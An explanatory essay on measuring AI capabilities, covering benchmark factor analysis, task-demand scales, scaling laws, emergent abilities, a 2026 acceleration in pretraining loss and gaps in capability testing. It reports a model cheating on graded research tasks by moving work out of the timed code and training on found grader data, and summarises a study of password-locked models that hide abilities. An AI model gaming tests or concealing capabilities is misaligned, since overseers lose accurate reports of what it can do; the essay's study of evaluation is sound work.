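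The method fits surprisingly well for one that uses a single number per model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But the ability it measures is whatever the available benchmarks have in common, and Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would give it about twice the weight, which could change the models' estimated abilities even if the models stayed the same.

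### Rating the tasks instead

Principal components and item response theory both infer abilities by comparing many models, so the results can change when new models are added. The analyst also has to guess what each factor means. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) started from the tasks instead, examining what each question requires.

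The researchers wrote 18 scales. Eleven describe abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five describe areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and three example questions for every level. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The solver has to realize that Sally will still look in the basket. This puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

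Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and discussed their ratings until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

A model's profile comes from its own answers to these questions. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for science, so a failure probably reflects a lack of scientific knowledge. They fit a falling S-curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 62% of these questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average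 to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

This is an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, which changes whenever someone makes the test harder. It also explains why models fail. A model with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a question that demands a 4, no matter how much science it knows.

To predict success on particular questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of 15 models. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured its quality by how often it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure and a perfect predictor 1. The weighted average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks that the classifier had not seen, and 0.75 when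 they held back whole benchmarks. (Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, describes the method as about 88% accurate for models like GPT-4o. This seems to be GPT-4o's 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions.)

Six of the scales were enough for comparably good predictions, which supports the idea that a fairly short list of abilities can predict much of a model's performance. But the drop on unseen benchmarks was mainly in the reasoning models, where the measure fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where these models fail. This weakness matters for release decisions, which usually concern a model stronger than those before it. The first version of the scales also covers only text questions, so it has not been shown to predict how an agent will handle a long job.

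### How uneven are the models?

Models often fail at tasks that people would expect to be easier than ones they can do, which limits how well a single number can describe them. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known early demonstration. It reports an experiment in which 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group worked either with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new product, those with GPT-4 finished about 12% more, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated much higher.

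The researchers also designed a business problem that looked about equally difficult but that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Many of the consultants, though experienced professionals, could not tell that the task was beyond the model's abilities.

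The experiment measured people working with a model. It doesn't show how common tasks like the second problem were, because the researchers chose that problem so that GPT-4 would fail. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and current models would handle many of the tasks it failed. But performance is still uneven, as the gap between GPT-5.2's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index showed.

Some of the unevenness follows a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the data behind its index. The first component captured about half of the variation and was again a broad average. The second was only borderline significant. A model's value on it rose with scores on tests in which an agent uses a computer, and fell with scores on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description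 of Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues saw something similar when they compared actual scores with their formula's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and each company's strengths have probably shifted since.

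Differences like these are easy to miss when the best models tie on a leaderboard, as the top coding models nearly did in Amin's data. Amin also tested how well a coding score predicts a graduate-level science score. Across 34 models from ten companies, the correlation was 0.72, so the coding score accounts for only about half of the variation in the science score. For a model that scores 80% on the coding test, the fitted line predicts 87% in science, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 71% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points below the line, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, scored about three points above it.

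A model's distance from the line can change while its parameters stay the same. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points toward science when it had more computing time to answer.

### Does one ability cause the others?

A strong first component shows that scores vary together across a group of models. It doesn't show that each model contains a general ability that produces all its scores. Across countries, the numbers of dentists and refrigerators rise together because richer countries have more of both, even though neither causes the other. The general factor in AI might similarly reflect how much money and effort developers put into their models.

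Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. The benchmark table would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI considers Claude's pattern slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

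Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity, which almost everyone accepts, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, which many reject. One rival explanation is that each test draws on many small skills, and scores rise together because the tests share some of them. Zhou and colleagues found good evidence of such overlap in AI benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of their other scales. Some of the correlation between benchmarks may therefore come from how people write tests.

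A better way to investigate the cause than correlating scores is to change how a model is built or trained and see which abilities change together. Zhou and colleagues came closer to this by comparing different types of model. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at questions about what other people believe, so it looks as if this training improves a range of abilities. But small models trained to imitate larger reasoning models had much of their reasoning ability and much less of their knowledge, so a model can gain one without gaining as much of the other. The models also differed in other ways, which could explain some of these results. Some improvements are probably broad, but developers probably still have to add a good deal piece by piece.

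The distinction matters after a release as well as before. In a deep world, nobody could make a model much more dangerous in one field without making it better in general, so a rise in its index would give some warning. In a contingent world, someone could train a modest model on one kind of attack and barely change its index. The evidence does not rule out a contingent world, so an assessor should not rely on the index for warning.

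### What a good index can miss

Suppose that ten tests measure a set of models. Nine of the tests agree perfectly, and the tenth, which measures how well a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, has no correlation with the others. The first principal component would explain exactly 90% of the variation in scores, but it would be useless for predicting the virus test. Without that test, it would explain 100%. Principal component analysis gives every test the same weight, whereas for a release decision the virus test may matter more than all the others combined.

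The real case is less extreme, because dangerous abilities usually correlate somewhat with general ability. A model that can't follow a scientific paper won't be much help with a virus. A high index is therefore a good reason to test thoroughly for specific harms, and an index well above any earlier model's is a stronger reason. But a low or unchanged index doesn't justify skipping those tests. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may get a low value despite being very capable in their own field.

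The choice of benchmarks makes this a practical problem. Ho and colleagues used a list with one benchmark devoted to cybersecurity, Cybench, and none that tests practical laboratory work in biology. Epoch AI now publishes a separate cybersecurity index, for which it had to add many tests that are not in the general index. The general index already had enough tests for mathematics and software engineering.

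Propensities and safeguards are even harder to summarize in one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, most of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three was strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that sounded harmful. Another factor, which included a test of truthfulness, had almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). A developer that averaged such tests into a safety score could probably raise the score just by making its model refuse more often, without necessarily making it more truthful.

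## Can abilities be predicted before training?

A developer commits most of the money for a model before there is anything to test. If it could predict from the budget what the model would be able to do, it could prepare safeguards in time or decide not to train the model. Developers can forecast a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text on average. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Developers are much worse at forecasting whether a model will manage a particular task. Ganguli and colleagues based their 2022 paper on this contrast, writing that large generative models have a predictable loss but "unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs, and outputs".

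Developers can't predict everything users will type, so they may not learn that a model has some ability until somebody asks for it. For example, Ganguli and colleagues tried using a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose. Outputs are hard to predict even when the input is known. Someone making a forecast before training faces both problems and also doesn't know whether the model will have the ability.

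### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models of different sizes. In its simplest form it is a power law,

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants estimated from smaller models. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b × log C, which is a straight line. A developer can therefore train several small models, draw a line through their losses on logarithmic axes, and extend it to the budget of the big run.

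Suppose a model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 3.00 and the exponent b is 0.05, close to the value for compute that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.891, which lowers it to about 2.67.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
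|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10^21 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 10^22 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 10^23 | 2.12 | 12.0% |

The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before (0.33, then 0.29, then 0.26), although it adds ten times as much compute.

Ganguli and colleagues report that real losses stay very close to such a line over several orders of magnitude if the developer increases model size, data and compute together. They compare these three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which a shortage of one limits the product. The line can't keep falling forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model.

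Ganguli and colleagues argue that this regularity "de-risks" investment. A company can calculate what it will cost to reach a given loss. Since a lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks, the company can also expect a more broadly useful product, even if nobody knows exactly what it will be good at. They illustrated this by using language models to recommend products, a task for which the models had hardly any specific training data. Performance improved with model size. A year later, OpenAI gave a more impressive demonstration. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the company had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

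### Three abrupt changes

Unlike the loss, the abilities that Ganguli and colleagues collected from earlier papers improved abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the model with 280 billion scored 60%. In a series of Google models that wrote short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% with 68 billion parameters to 13% with 138 billion. It had risen very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

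These models are long obsolete, and current ones do all of this easily, but the cases still show how a forecast can fail. Someone extrapolating from the results of the small GPT-3 models would have concluded that language models can't add.

Some of these cases are more convincing than others. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between about 7 and 280 billion parameters, so the MMLU score may have climbed steadily over that fortyfold range. The programming result has no such gap, but its jump is the smallest of the three.

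A model's overall loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly, because any one task makes up a tiny part of the text on which the loss is measured. Suppose that one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a three-digit addition. A model that can only guess among ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 on those tokens. If a larger model's loss on them drops to 0.1, its overall loss falls by 2.2 millionths, too little to notice on a chart. Other abilities may appear at other model sizes, and with thousands of them the overall loss can fall smoothly even if each ability appears abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

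An investor mostly needs to know a model's average performance, whereas someone deciding whether it is safe to release may need to know about one specific ability. Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, in a large model but not in the smaller ones its developer tested first. So a company can be confident enough to pay for a bigger model while having little idea which new risks it will bring. Ganguli and colleagues expected developers to keep building such models anyway, for commercial and scientific reasons and for prestige.

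### Is the suddenness real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this pattern its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples, many from BIG-bench. On a typical chart, performance stays near the level of guessing as models get larger, then rises steeply.

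Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from researchers' choice of scoring rule. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
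|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% is a big improvement, but on a test that counts only entirely correct answers, the score stays low. A later rise from 90% to 99% increases the score so much that it looks like a breakthrough.

The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less sudden. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. This is a rough calculation because GPT-3 did not process numbers digit by digit and some sums have four digits. But a forecaster who might have dismissed a rise from 1% to 8% would have had good reason to expect more improvement after seeing per-digit accuracy rise from 22% to 43%.

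Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps too, since a model gets no credit for giving the right option a probability of 24% if it gives a wrong one 26%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench came from either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer, the curves became smooth. They could also make ordinary image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

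Small tests can also make abilities seem to appear suddenly. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it look as if it had no ability at all. Schaeffer and colleagues used a much larger set of questions and found that small models did better than chance at arithmetic where they had seemed to fail completely.

However, users often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number may fail or go to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong token may not run. An attacker's code also has to work as a whole. For these purposes, the strict scoring rule measures what people care about, so a sudden rise in the score is a sudden rise in what they can do with the model, even if a smoother measure shows gradual improvement.

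Tracking accuracy per token in a series of small models can provide a warning. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% across the series, an assessor can infer that fully correct answers will soon become common. The assessor has to know which task to watch and have reference answers for it. Errors also have to be roughly independent, which is doubtful for long jobs, where an agent might notice an early mistake or base all its later work on it.

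Not all the jumps are products of the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and then improved, even with smooth scoring rules. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites this among the evidence that carefully chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. That seems a fair conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the famous charts, but they did not show that every ability grows gradually.

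### How good are forecasts for single tasks?

OpenAI had some success with GPT-4. According to its technical report, the company predicted how often the model would solve a set of short programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It averaged the logarithms of the success rates, which makes progress visible while the rates are still tiny, and left out the hardest problems. The report also describes a task where simple extrapolation fails. Models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, ignoring how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

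Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance falls as models get larger, and U-shaped scaling when it falls and then rises. A forecaster who has seen only the fall will wrongly predict that performance will keep falling.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to see how often task performance at large scale can be predicted from the losses of smaller models. A straight line fitted the suitably transformed scores closely in only 39% of cases, although earlier work had suggested that performance follows such a line. The researchers also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend, so a good fit in one laboratory's set-up might not hold in another's.

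*Small-Scale Experiments* summarises this result as only 39% of tasks scaling "reliably", which is a little stronger than the abstract supports. Some of the remaining 61% may follow a different curve that a forecaster could learn to use. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which curve a new ability will follow, and a safety forecast would need that information.

Forecasters can make the job easier by first predicting the loss from the compute, then predicting the task score from the loss. The first step is reliable, so most of the uncertainty is in the second. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that makes the second step look more promising. Models with the same training data and the same loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture, training settings or how they split text into tokens.

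The condition about data is hard to meet because developers change their data all the time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much this matters. They trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, with different combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the models had learned from different text, they couldn't be compared by loss, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

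The two kinds of gain were mostly independent. If they multiply, the 2019 recipe needed about 44 times as much compute as the 2025 recipe to get the same result. A scaling law fitted to the old recipe would therefore badly underestimate a model built with the new one, even though the law was correct for the models it described. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that better designs also made much larger training runs possible. Their two factors, and therefore the figure of 44, should not be applied to the leading companies' models.

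Forecasts based on existing models, such as Ruan and colleagues' forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent, avoid part of this problem because they don't need the training recipe. They still depend on the new model resembling the old ones. Most developers now follow the initial training on text, called pretraining, with a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever earned a good score. The pretraining loss is settled before this stage begins, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns from reinforcement learning.

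### The loss itself changed pace in 2026

Even pretraining loss, which had seemed to change smoothly, turned out to be less steady than it had looked. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards, and accepted that publishing it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

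The post calls the loss log-perplexity. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while newer models are below 0.8. Those figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and more than 45% for the correct token. They are far better than those in the table above, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

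Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Another possible problem, raised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new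 one makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are. That could make the trend before 2026 seem flatter than it was, but it would not explain the steep fall afterwards.

The break does not contradict the scaling laws, because they relate loss to compute, whereas OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. If compute grew by the same factor every year, a power law would give a slightly smaller improvement each year, as in the table. A sudden speed-up therefore means that OpenAI began to increase its compute faster, found a better recipe, or did both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI plot the same losses against training compute, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

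In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation of what happened. OpenAI had widely reported trouble scaling up its pretraining for about two years. The model it called Spud came out around March 2026, close to the bend in the chart, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then quickly used computing power that it already had. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right, only that any alternative has to improve on it.

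Anthropic's figures give this account some support. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the levels are not comparable. If the catch-up explanation is correct, OpenAI's loss should stop falling so steeply once the company has used up its backlog. Pachocki expects otherwise, and thinks a run of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

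### Loss and ability can part ways

The years when pretraining loss stayed flat may be more useful for forecasting abilities than the year when it fell steeply. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

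Kaplan, who helped establish the scaling laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also concludes from his company's data that loss misses much of what makes its models capable. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index with almost no change in loss.

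The two kinds of measure even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability and found that three began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not directed their reinforcement learning at that sort of task. When OpenAI's loss did start to drop in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a matching break in trend, according to Techkoll. METR's researchers say this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra reasoning tokens, which can raise or hold back benchmark scores independently of the loss.

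This is a problem for Pachocki's proposal as well as for forecasting. He suggests that companies agree on limits to the loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A model could then become much more capable without crossing a loss limit.

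Pachocki's record also shows that the loss is of little use for predicting which abilities come next. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". According to overfeed.news, one of OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast does not cover which capabilities those would be. If the loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months.

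## How much does testing miss?

Because developers can forecast so little about particular abilities, they have to test the finished model for them. A test score is a lower bound on capability, since a model may fail at a task it is able to do. A model that breaks into a test network can break into at least some networks. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have worded the request badly, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too early.

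*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets, and possesses one if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Finding good prompts, tools and training methods is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers saw and what they could have seen with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how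 the testers elicited them.

Scores can also be too high, so a score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if somebody has checked how the model got it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two new ways the model cheated on research tasks. It once moved all the relevant computation out of the part of a program that the test timed, and in another task it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic threw these runs out.

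The "evaluation gap" described in the International AI Safety Report 2026 is not in itself evidence of danger. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, incomplete testing creates uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. If it did, no test result could ever reassure anyone. It is more useful to ask how big the gap tends to be and when it grows.

### Abilities nobody asks about

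Testers can miss an ability completely if they never think of the task that would reveal it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with their recidivism experiment. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had published on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The data included whether each person reoffended and their score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. Ganguli and colleagues turned each record into a short description of the person's sex, age, charge and earlier convictions, and asked a language model whether the person would reoffend. The prompt also contained 50 other defendants with the correct answers, less than 1% of the data. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

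Nobody had trained the models for this task, but the larger ones did better at it. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, which uses 137 facts about each defendant.

The model's mistakes were also racially biased in much the same way. A false positive here is someone whom the program expects to reoffend but who doesn't. With COMPAS, the false-positive rate for Black defendants was 1.92 times the rate for white defendants. With the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 if the prompt left out race and 2.21 if it included race, although including it made no significant difference to accuracy. (In absolute terms, the model made fewer false positives than COMPAS in both groups.)

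An accuracy of 63% is poor, and Ganguli and colleagues call both predictors unreliable. They also warn that the data contain measurement errors and biases, and that other measures of fairness could give a different picture. But they were mainly interested in the model's ability to do the task at all. Its developer had built it to predict text, and standard benchmarks would not have shown that it could also score defendants about as well as a commercial product. They think large models probably have many other undiscovered skills. These models are now obsolete, but it is no easier to think of every use for newer ones.

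*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines what testing misses as the relevant capabilities minus the assessed ones. This difference can't be calculated, because nobody has a list of the relevant capabilities.

### Better prompts, tools and budgets

Even when testers pick the right task, they may not know the best way to present it to the model. People had been using GPT-3 for about two years before researchers at Google published chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. This method uses a few worked examples to get a model to reason step by step. Anyone who had tested a model's mathematical ability without it had underestimated that ability, and could correct the estimate without changing the model.

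Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected improvements of this kind and put them on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a certain score with the improvement. If an ordinary model would need compute C′ to get the same score without it, the gain is

C′ / C.

The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting comes from Google's PaLM models. On two sets of mathematical word problems, the method helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model would have. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the smaller model took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the larger about 2.5 × 10^24. The estimated gain is the ratio of the two, roughly 9, which means that the prompting method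 helped at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

The table gives some of their other estimates.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 times higher |
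| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Software that lets the model act, check the result and try again | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single one. The figure for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high, because Google had trained the 540-billion-parameter version on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder to match, and the gains were smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models. A gain can also look large only because extra training does little for that benchmark, and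 researchers have an incentive to report the tests on which their method does well. Still, most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a company can often afford to improve a leading model even if it couldn't afford to train one.

How much testing misses also depends on how many attempts the tester's budget allows. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. An attacker can often see at once whether an attempt worked, so a low success rate may be good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, but an attacker would need only one working exploit.

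Long single runs show the same effect. When outside testers tried Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against computer networks, its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. Anthropic therefore calls the results a lower bound and thinks a higher limit would probably have raised them. If the scores had levelled off well before the limit, there would have been stronger evidence that the tests had captured most of what the model could do. If token prices fall, a criminal group may later be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford this year.

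The software around a model can affect its test results as much as the choice of model. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on an AI chip. Anthropic rates a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. With the standard software, Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold, just short of the 8-hour mark and less than its predecessor Opus 4.5 (252-fold). With an experimental set-up, it reached 427-fold, far past the 40-hour mark and more than Anthropic reports for the much stronger Mythos Preview (399-fold).

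Small changes to the task can have odd effects too. Anthropic asked several models to build an exploit from any of a set of Firefox crashes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs. From reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised these two as the most promising and wasted its effort on them, since it couldn't exploit them successfully. Without them, it found other bugs that it could use. A tester who had run only the original version would have underestimated Sonnet's ability.

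### Abilities hidden on purpose

Failed elicitation is hard to study in ordinary models because a tester who doesn't find an ability usually can't tell whether it was there. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training a model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and could measure how much of it they had recovered.

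For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. They also locked the ability to do mathematics, explain what was wrong with a piece of code, and answer MMLU questions. Fine-tuning on good answers removed the lock. For tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of a multiple-choice answer gives a model much less to learn from than a whole program does. Training on one area, such as one branch of mathematics, usually unlocked the others as well, even if they had different passwords.

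Poor examples worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often well below its hidden level, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. They point out that this weakens some real assessments, such as Anthropic's search for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, which involved fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude.

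Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. One of the methods sampled 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If 1% of the answers are right, a round contains about six correct ones, but if 0.01% are right, it has only a 6% chance of containing any.

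These results are fairly reassuring about using fine-tuning to test models like those of 2024. However, the lock was simple and the models were small. Tiny models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also think that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than ones they had just trained into a model. Their experiments don't cover what a model could do with new tools or extensive further training.

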